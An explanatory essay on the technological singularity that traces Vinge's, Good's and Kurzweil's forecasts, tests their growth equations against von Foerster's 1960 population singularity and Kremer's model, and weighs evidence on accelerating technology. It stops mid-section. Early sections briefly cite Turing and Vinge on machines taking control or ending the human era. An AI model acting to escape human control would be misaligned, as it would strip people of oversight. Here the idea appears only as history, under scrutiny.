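# The technological singularity: the forecast of superintelligent machines and human transcendence of biology within about thirty years

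## What the forecast says and who made it

The technological singularity is a predicted transition in which superhuman intelligence, or very fast technological change, ends the human world as we know it. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and humans to merge with them by 2045. The two forecasts overlap but describe different events, and both draw on ideas from the 1950s and 1960s.

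All versions of the forecast use two terms. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do the intellectual work of a capable person. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Both definitions depend on the word "intelligence", which has no agreed meaning. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) define it as an agent's capacity to optimise the world according to its preferences, efficiently and across many domains. This definition has the advantage of not using the human mind as the standard.

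### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" first appeared in this sense in an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and everyday life were changing ever faster. The trend seemed to lead to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, but Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) printed it as a direct quotation from von Neumann. Ulam gave no date for the singularity and did not mention thinking machines. Vinge, who also cited the passage, thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind.

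Alan Turing thought in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", so people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the text in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. The statistician I. J. Good described how machines could come to surpass people, first in 1959 and then in a widely cited paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century,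 and that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to describe its successors, because ultraintelligent machines would design them on principles he could not guess.

Vinge had used the word "singularity" in a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983 and in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). In the 1993 paper, which he wrote for a symposium that NASA sponsored, he gave it a definite content. The singularity is the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and the cause is the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, accelerating technology would produce only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed.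 He listed four routes by which it might come:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the natural human intellect.

Retellings tend to include only the first of these. Vinge thought that intelligence amplification, which means improving or extending human minds instead of building separate machines, was very likely the easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, because a human mind already embodies solutions to the hardest design problems. He supposed that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also guessed that the internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might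 bring on the singularity before anything else did. Progress in artificial intelligence alone is therefore a test of only part of his forecast.

Vinge also distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, while a "strongly superhuman" mind differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, he doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight even if it were sped up and given a thousand years of living. He thought most speculation concerned the weak sort, but that the strong sort was the better guide to what would follow.

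He named signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until it caused true technological unemployment, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. The event itself would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. He could only compare what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later to the rise of humankind among the animals. He thought human extinction was possible. In the kindest outcome humans would become their own successors, but he found even that deeply strange, because minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves would not have selves in the familiar sense.

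### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil based his forecast of the singularity on trends. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and his 2001 essay, he set out what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress at an exponentially rising rate because each stage supplies the methods that create the next. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant factor in each equal period, such as doubling every year. Kurzweil claimed that computing follows a double exponential, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, because success attracts investment.

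Kurzweil's definition of the singularity follows from the trend. In the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines it as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". The definition does not mention a superhuman machine, but he sees machines as the means of the transformation. In *So what is the singularity?*, a dialogue he wrote the same year, Kurzweil (2005) expected non-biological intelligence to match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then far exceed it. In *The Futurist* in 2006, he put the combination of human brain power and computer power at the centre of the singularity.

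The word "singularity" is misleading here. A mathematical singularity is a finite date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. Hyperbolic growth has one, because 1/(T − t) becomes infinite when the time t reaches T. Exponential growth and the faster double exponential growth both stay finite at every date. Kurzweil agreed that growth rates would stay finite and that progress would only look infinite to people with unimproved brains.

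The date 2045 comes from Kurzweil's judgement about how much expansion of intelligence is enough, not from an equation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book's argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, gives his reasoning. He rejected the early 2030s because intelligence would not have expanded profoundly enough by then. He chose the mid-2040s because the computing capacity produced in a single year would then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Someone who accepted every curve in the book could reasonably set a different threshold and pick another decade.

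Kurzweil has not changed the dates. According to the website for his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and human minds will merge with it by 2045.

Vinge and Kurzweil differ most on what would become of humanity. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Kurzweil held that the new intelligence would still represent human civilisation, because it would derive from human designs and humans would merge with it. He thought that to people who stayed biological, the superhuman minds would look like "transcendent servants", satisfying human wishes with a trivial share of their power.

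### Three meanings of one word

By 2007, "singularity" referred to several theses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted them into schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). For each school, he described a core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the future. Its strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive.

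Yudkowsky called Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole past which nobody outside can see. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. The strong form holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind will do takes a mind at least as good. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves can be predicted only by someone who plays at its level.

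The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself in the same school. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process quickly leads to superintelligence.

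Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might predict conditions in 2099 by extending the historical trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, nobody can know what happens after that arrival. The strong explosion claim also conflicts with the forecast, because it implies that progress will stop following the old trend once faster minds are producing it.

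People do accept one meaning and reject another. Kurzweil accepts superhuman intelligence but denies the limit to prediction. He wrote in 2001 that human powers of abstraction suffice for meaningful statements about life after the singularity. A contributor to *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* argued similarly that humans may be like ants to the minds that come later, but simpler creatures survive by anticipating the parts of human behaviour that matter to them. The chess example supports the same point, since a spectator who cannot foresee one of Deep Blue's moves can still foresee that it will beat him. Vinge does not really hold the strong claim either, since he spent the last part of his paper on what post-singularity minds would be like. One can also believe, as von Neumann did, that technology is accelerating towards some break in history without having a view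 about thinking machines.

The ambiguity still causes confusion. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk has made the same claim. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported both remarks and defined the singularity as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution, which is Good's meaning. It found only pieces of that loop in place, with humans still choosing research goals and checking results. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disputed Altman's claim on similar grounds, arguing that AI cannot yet learn as it runs or make itself smarter. These objections do not settle the matter under Kurzweil's definition, because a period of irreversible change could begin while people still run the laboratories. Under Vinge's definition, the question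 is whether any existing entity is more intelligent than a human.

### The dates

"About thirty years" summarizes several forecasts, and the table shows what each forecaster predicted. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, made a case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Years ahead |
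|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | First ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | 35 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | By 2023 | 30 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | 36 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level machines | 2029 | 24 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | 40 |

Vinge also gave a looser version of his date. After a colleague complained that enthusiasts always say "thirty years", he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

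Vinge's 2023 is better compared with Kurzweil's 2029, the year machines match people, than with his 2045. Since 2029 falls inside Vinge's wider range, the two forecasts are closer than 2023 and 2045 suggest. They disagree much more about what comes next. Vinge thought the human era might end within months or even days of the first superhuman intelligence, whereas Kurzweil left sixteen years between human-level machines and the singularity.

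### How the idea spread

In the 1990s the singularity was mainly a topic for science-fiction writers and a few researchers. *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of responses to the paper, includes one by the novelist David Brin, who imagined descendants living almost like gods and hoped they would think well of their ancestors. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012 and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Newspapers also covered Kurzweil's book, including the Los Angeles Times in *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*.

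In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize competitions, announced Singularity University, an unaccredited private institute that taught people to apply "exponential technologies" to large social problems. Its programme was based on the idea of accelerating change. It had little in common beyond the name with the Singularity Institute, which was concerned with the intelligence explosion and whether anyone could make its outcome safe. Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 that people were mashing the different schools of thought together into "Singularity paste", and that newspaper readers often learned none of the theses and came away with only the impression of a religion for nerds.

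### The argument as premises

Put together from its various authors, the full forecast needs six premises.

1. **Technology accelerates.** The rate of progress rises over time, across technology as a whole and not just in a few favoured fields.
2. **Computing power per dollar keeps rising.** The usual measure is price-performance, the calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys.
3. **Enough computing power yields human-level AI.** Once the hardware matches the brain, the software follows without a long delay.
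4. **Human-level AI soon yields superintelligence.** Good's intelligence explosion is the best-known reason for thinking so.
5. **The same technologies free humans from biology.** Medicine might reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which it adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. People might also join their brains to machines, or move to them altogether by whole brain emulation ("uploading"), which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer.
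6. **Nothing stops the process.** Physical limits, shortages, laws and deliberate choice all fail to halt it. Vinge's reason was competition: a country that banned the technology would merely let another get it first.

Only Kurzweil's forecast needs all six premises. Good's intelligence explosion needs the fourth and a first machine, however slowly that machine arrives. Vinge based his date on the hardware trend, so his forecast needs the second and sixth. It also needs the third, unless networks, interfaces or biology produce superhuman intelligence first. He was cautious about the third because he expected the software to involve many false starts and to come only after hardware had substantially surpassed the brain. His forecast doesn't need the fifth, because superhuman minds could end the human era without extending human lives.

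The forecast requires all six premises to be true, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance and treated them as independent would give the forecast about 26 per cent. But the premises are not independent. A superintelligence, for example, would presumably be very good at medicine. That person could therefore defend a higher figure, up to 80 per cent.

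## Growth equations and what they predict

The premise that technology accelerates is ambiguous, because exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic growth all accelerate. They can look alike for years before they separate. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first grow at a rate of 10 per cent a year.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
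| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.4 | 595 | none |
| 30 | 20 | 194 million | none |

The growth rate stays at 10 per cent in the exponential column, but in the double exponential column the rate itself grows at 10 per cent a year, reaching 27 per cent by year 10 and 74 per cent by year 20.

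In the hyperbolic column, the growth rate is proportional to the quantity, so it is 20 per cent at size 2 and 40 per cent at size 4. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before. The first takes five years and the second two and a half, and because the times keep halving, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. After year 10, the formula, 10/(10 − t), gives only negative numbers, which are meaningless as sizes.

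After five years, the last two columns differ by about 4 per cent. Few historical records are accurate enough to show a difference that small.

### Kurzweil's derivation

Kurzweil set out the mathematics of his forecast in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. His model starts with two quantities. V is the power of computation per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge:

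V = c₁W

He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which is ordinary exponential growth. V grows at the same exponential rate.

Kurzweil thought his data on computers showed something faster. By his count, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by 2005. He therefore added the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumed that these grow exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). New knowledge now depends on both the power of computers and the amount spent on them:

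dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution is W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)), a double exponential. Growth is faster than exponential only because spending rises, which is an assumption of the model. If spending levelled off, N would be constant and growth would be exponential.

A mathematical singularity appears if knowledge feeds back on itself more strongly. Suppose that dW/dt = W^a, with a greater than 1. Dividing both sides by W^a and integrating gives

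W = 1/[(a − 1)(T − t)]^(1/(a − 1))

where the starting value of W fixes the date T. As t approaches T the bracket shrinks to zero and W becomes infinite. With a = 2 this is the simple hyperbola 1/(T − t). The date is very sensitive to a. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at first by 10 per cent a year becomes infinite after 10 years if a is 2, after 100 years if a is 1.1 and after 1,000 years if a is 1.01. At a = 1 it never does.

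Kurzweil worked through this case and rejected it. He found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy". He also thought the trends matched a double exponential, so his singularity is not a mathematical one.

His reason for choosing the double exponential rules out reaching infinity, but finite matter and energy would also stop a double exponential sooner or later. That reason therefore doesn't favor a double exponential over a hyperbola that breaks off shortly before its final date.

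He also offered a second route to the double exponential, based on networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil considered this too high, because a doubling of the internet does not double its value to each user, and he preferred n log n. Applied to knowledge, this gives his equation 14:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

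He gives the solution as exp(e^t), but that function solves dW/dt = W ln W. The equation he wrote has the solution exp(Ce^t − 1), where C depends on the starting value. The error is minor because both functions are double exponentials. The middle column of the table above follows his equation exactly if t counts decades. The choice of network rule matters far more, because if he had applied Metcalfe's n² to knowledge, a would equal 2 and W would become infinite at a finite date.

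### Knowledge that never gets harder to add

The derivation depends on c₂ being constant, which means that a given amount of computation adds the same amount of knowledge however much people already know. Kurzweil called his model conservative because real innovations multiply one another's effects instead of adding up. His examples were a better circuit technology, a processor design that overlaps its operations and a faster algorithm, each of which multiplies a computer's speed regardless of the others. But the model is conservative only about the effect of each innovation, and it doesn't account for the possibility that people find the easy innovations first.

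The result changes a good deal if each unit of computation adds less knowledge as W rises, so that dW/dt is proportional to W^(1 − b) for some b above zero. The percentage growth rate then falls over time. With b = 0.5 and the same initial growth rate of 10 per cent as in the table, W reaches only 2.25 after ten years and 6.25 after thirty, compared with 2.7 and 20 under exponential growth. If spending grows exponentially, W also grows exponentially in the long run, at the constant rate c₄/b, but not double exponentially. Even a very small b eventually prevents double exponential growth, though the smaller b is, the longer the effect takes to show.

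If innovations multiply strongly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, the exponent exceeds 1 and the equation produces the infinity that Kurzweil rejected. If the difficulty has the larger effect, growth is slower than he forecast. His basic equation describes the case in which the two effects cancel exactly.

Economists had already argued about this exponent. In 1992 Charles Jones objected that growth theorists had no good reason to set it at 1, and thought a lower value more plausible because productivity growth since the Second World War had been constant or declining. Michael Kremer took up the point in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), a study of long-run history. He ruled out any value above 1, because income growth per head would then have sped up far more during the twentieth century than it did. Using rough modern figures for productivity and population growth,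 he calculated an exponent of two-fifths. That estimate concerns technology in general and human inventors, so it does not settle the value for computing, though it does show that 1 is not a cautious default.

### The population singularity of 2026

One well-known forecast did contain a mathematical singularity, and its date has now passed. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, fitted an equation to human population growth and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke, because 13 November was Heinz von Foerster's birthday, but the year came from the data.

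They began with the usual model of animal populations, in which growth slows as numbers rise because the animals compete for food and space. This works for fruit flies in milk bottles. They suggested that people differ because they can communicate and form coalitions, so that a larger population may deal with nature better than a smaller one. In that case the growth rate should rise with population. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was

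N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7 per cent, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years. Since the exponent is so close to 1, the equation is nearly the same as Kurzweil's rejected case with a = 2.

They had some grounds for confidence. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also remarked that the forecast extended the record by only 4 per cent. That was true of the length of time, but the population would have had to grow from 3 billion to infinity in that period.

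The next table compares the curve with what happened.

| Date | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 |
| 1 July 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

The actual figure for 1960 is from Kremer. The 2000 figure is the 6 billion that the economist DeLong (1998) gave as the population at the time, plus two years' growth. The 2020 figure is calculated by counting back from the 8 billion that the United Nations announced for November 2022, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025). The last figure is a UN projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

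The curve matched world population well for more than thirty years after publication. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the start of population's fall behind the curve to about 1993, but growth rates had diverged from it earlier. On the curve, population should have grown by about 1.6 per cent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 per cent in the 1970s and 2.4 per cent in the 1980s. Kremer's figures for the same decades are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 per cent. Growth was slowing when the equation predicted it would speed up, and the total stayed close to the curve only because population had been running ahead of it. In 1990 the forecast total was still a little lower than the actual one.

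### Why the growth stopped accelerating

Kremer explained why more people should mean faster growth, for which von Foerster and his colleagues had no economic theory. An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population.

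The other half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, better technology led to more people and not to richer people. Kremer writes output as Ap^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is less than 1 because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the last. Population rises until income per head falls back to the level at which people just replace themselves. It follows that population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, or about three times as fast if α is two-thirds. Putting the halves together, with g for each person's inventiveness, gives

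dp/dt = gp²/(1 − α)

which is hyperbolic growth.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. In the simplest version, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. The early figures are very uncertain, so his second test is a useful check. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500, when contact resumed. As predicted, the Old World led, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Kremer put the odds of getting the four inhabited regions in that order by chance at 1 in 24. This is suggestive, but a handful of regions can't rule out other explanations,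 and his model underestimated the population of the Americas relative to the Old World.

The same model explains the break. People can have only so many children, so as technology improves faster, it eventually outpaces population growth and income per head begins to rise. Rising income increases the number of surviving children people have at first, but reduces it at high incomes. Kremer cites several reasons for the decline, among them longer education and the rising value of parents' time, especially women's. Once income passes the turning point, further technological progress reduces population growth, so the loop from people to ideas to more people fails at its last step. Kremer published after population growth had begun to slow, so he did not predict the slowdown.

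The world average has fallen from four children per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to the demographer Frank Swiaczny in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Population still grows because people are living longer and the large generations born earlier are now having children themselves. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a similar fall, with the birth rate cut to about half and families of just over two children. They thought this would take a deliberate control mechanism, which they named a "peoplo-stat". TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite and used the equation to draw attention to the need for control. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK.

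The UN (2024) expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. According to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻's report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of only 9 billion, in 2056, and think world fertility probably fell below replacement level in 2026.

### What a good fit can show

The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the population fit with modern data in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). He plotted 1 divided by population against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line heading for zero. The line fits well from about 1700 to 2000 and reaches zero in 2030, close to the original date. But it does not fit the earlier record, in which population grew much more slowly, and the data bend away from it after 2000. Yakovenko attributes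 the faster growth after 1700 to fossil fuels. The law may therefore have held for only three hundred years, rather than the two thousand it seemed to cover. Kremer's tests for a break around 1800 gave mixed results.

Yakovenko then replaced the infinity with a peak. In his formula the time remaining, 2030 − t, becomes √((2030 − t)² + 32²), which never reaches zero. The fitted curve rises to 8.23 billion in 2030 and drops to 5.82 billion by 2062. It follows the data closely from 1700 to 2023, but the UN's figure for July 2026 is already above the predicted maximum. Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower, but adding recent growth of about 70 million a year to the Bank's 8.06 billion for 2023 also gives more than 8.23 billion by 2026. The formula's growth rate is further off. It implies about 0.4 per cent for 2026, while Statistics Times gives 0.83 per cent. Yakovenko allows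 that the peak might come a decade or two late, but his formula errs in the same way as the 1960 forecast, getting the growth rate wrong while the total still looks right.

An equation that fits the data well summarizes the period it covers and gives a reasonable way to fill gaps in the record. A good fit can also support a claim about what caused the growth, as the rising growth rate supports Kremer's claim that more people produced more ideas. It can justify a short extrapolation too, while that mechanism is known to be working.

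A good fit to past population data does not establish when the singularity would occur. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whose work Yakovenko discusses, fitted population data up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three gave decent fits with slightly different exponents. A good fit also gives little warning of a change in growth. When Kremer tested his long series for a break in 1970, his preferred method found little evidence of one, although growth had already begun to slow. A few recent decades have little effect on a fit to a million years of data, even when the forecast depends on them.

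An equation that reaches infinity at a finite date must fail before that date. Von Foerster's curve had to break by about 2026, whatever happened to birth rates. Kurzweil's double exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date, so we can't work out when it will stop from the algebra alone. Judging it requires checking whether each step of the loop still works: whether computers still add to knowledge at the assumed rate, and whether spending on them still grows.

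A broken loop may also restart in another form. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in his essay *1960* (2019) that slower population growth had cancelled the singularity by cutting the link between technology and the number of researchers. He added that AI might restore the link, because money could then buy researchers directly. The population curve stopped because people had fewer children as they got richer, and that cause would not apply to machines. New ideas would still be difficult to find, and runaway growth would depend on whether the extra machine researchers more than made up for that difficulty.

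## Whether technology as a whole is accelerating

The first premise of the forecast is that progress speeds up across technology as a whole. Kurzweil based it on the law of accelerating returns, which he applied to every evolutionary process from the first cells to the World Wide Web. Kurzweil's 2001 version of the law has two feedback loops. Better methods help create the next ones, and success attracts investment. Each method, or "paradigm", improves exponentially until it is exhausted, and then a new one takes over. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) gives the example of vacuum tubes. Engineers shrank the tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, but by then transistors already had a market in portable radios.

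Kurzweil claimed in 2001 that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years. He therefore expected the twenty-first century to produce about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. By the same measure, he estimated the progress of the whole twentieth century at 25 years in 2001 and at 20 years in 2004.

The figure of 20,000 years comes from counting all of each decade's progress at the rate reached by the end of that decade. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Kurzweil also thought the doubling time was shrinking, which could raise this total to 20,000.

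A more serious difficulty is that "a year of progress" has no agreed unit. If some measure of technology grows by 7.2 per cent a year, the amount it gains each year doubles every decade, as the law requires, but its percentage growth stays the same. Steady exponential growth therefore counts as acceleration only if progress is measured in absolute rather than percentage gains.

The essayist Freddie deBoer argues in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* that the great improvements in human life came between about 1870 and 1970. The fall in American infant mortality looks different in absolute and percentage terms, but neither measure shows acceleration. Infant deaths fell from 100 per 1,000 births in 1900 to about 20 in 1970, and are now a little under 6, so the rate dropped by 80 before 1970 and only 14 since. In percentage terms, it fell by about 2.3 per cent a year in both periods,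 although the pace over the last thirty years has been nearer 1 per cent.

### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's main evidence for the general law is a chart of milestones from early life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years for early life to a few years for recent technology.

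Such a line can appear even when the true rate of progress is constant. Suppose people made one important invention every five years for the last 8,000 years, and a historian lists a few of them, choosing more sparsely from earlier periods.

| Listed invention (years ago) | Years to the next listed invention | Inventions actually made in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
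| 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 500 | 250 | 50 |
| 250 | 125 | 25 |

Each gap is half the age of the event, so the points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. The acceleration comes entirely from how the historian chose inventions, keeping one in 800 from the earliest period and one in 25 from the latest. A historian using the same method in the year 1000 would have found the same line, with milestones clustered just before that year.

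A ten-year doubling also wouldn't produce a straight line. If the rate of progress had always doubled every decade, the gaps would double for every ten years further back. They would be about a thousand times longer a century ago and about 10³⁰ times longer a thousand years ago, so the points would curve steeply upwards. Kurzweil can reply that doubling took longer in the distant past, but then the chart isn't evidence for a ten-year doubling now.

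The long-run acceleration may still be real. Archaeologists find stone tools that barely changed over vast periods, and historians' neglect of earlier inventions cannot explain that. Economists also accept that productivity grows faster now than it did before the Industrial Revolution. But the chart cannot show how fast progress is accelerating, or whether it is still accelerating at all.

### Modis and the fifteen lists

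The physicist Theodore Modis had collected the data for the chart. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) complained that Kurzweil had presented the data as evidence from fifteen independent sources. Kurzweil had answered the suspicion that someone picked the events to fit the line by saying that different compilers, working separately, had found the same trend.

Modis had gathered fourteen lists and had warned in his own articles that two of them were not independent, because the other twelve had strongly influenced both. One of the two came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, which Modis supplied, and the other consisted of Modis's own guesses. Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar was the only list that came with dates for the whole span from the big bang to the internet. Another source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for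 a class. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

About a dozen lists by different people still remain, so the trend is not one person's invention. But their agreement doesn't resolve the objection about thinning, because every compiler knows more about the recent past, and combining independent lists only cancels out errors that differ between compilers.

Modis also objected that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Kurzweil agrees about individual paradigms, but thinks overall progress is a cascade of S-curves, each beginning as the last one flattens. For the total to stay exponential, each new paradigm must arrive on time and raise the ceiling by a similar factor. This has happened several times in a row in computing, but that doesn't mean it must happen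 again or that it happens in other fields.

Modis tried to calculate how much growth remained. Kurzweil had described the present as the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes explosive. Modis looked at three cases and placed the knee at 28 per cent of the final ceiling for world population, 10 per cent for American oil production and about 3 per cent for the number of transistors on a chip. He concluded that growth after the knee is always less than a hundredfold, and in a later chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he put the remaining growth at only about tenfold. But he also pointed out that an exponential curve has no knee, since the apparent bend moves whenever someone rescales the graph. His own estimate has the same weakness, because dating the population explosion from the seventeenth century instead of 1950 changes the population figure from 28 per cent to 8. The S-curve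 is a good reason to expect limits, but Modis's method does not show where they are.

### Rates of improvement across technologies

Records of cost and performance avoid the need to choose milestones. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. They tested several formulas by fitting each to the early part of a record and using it to predict the rest. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, was the most accurate. A formula in which cost falls exponentially with time did almost as well.

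This supports Kurzweil's claim that exponential improvement is not limited to computer chips. But a cost that falls by the same percentage every year is not falling faster in percentage terms, and the rates differ greatly between technologies. The sample also favours successful products, because few people keep long records of those that failed.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2021) studied a far wider range of technologies in *Technological Improvement Rate Predictions for All Technologies*. They sorted about 97 per cent of US patents into 1,757 technological fields and used the position of each field's patents in the citation network to estimate how fast the field improves. They had calibrated the method on technologies whose improvement rates had been measured. The estimates range from about 2 per cent a year for mechanical skin treatments to over 200 per cent for some network software. Most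 of the fastest-improving fields are based on software.

A technology that improves by 2 per cent a year takes 35 years to double in performance, so evidence from software is a poor guide to the pace elsewhere. These rates are estimates rather than direct measurements, and with only one rate per field, they cannot show whether any field's rate is rising. The rates differ widely between fields, so any figure for "technology as a whole" is an average that depends on how much weight each field gets.

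### The cost of new ideas

Improvement can continue at a steady rate only because people put more and more effort into it. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by dividing the growth rate of a technology, or of the economy's productivity, by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers consistently, they divided research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

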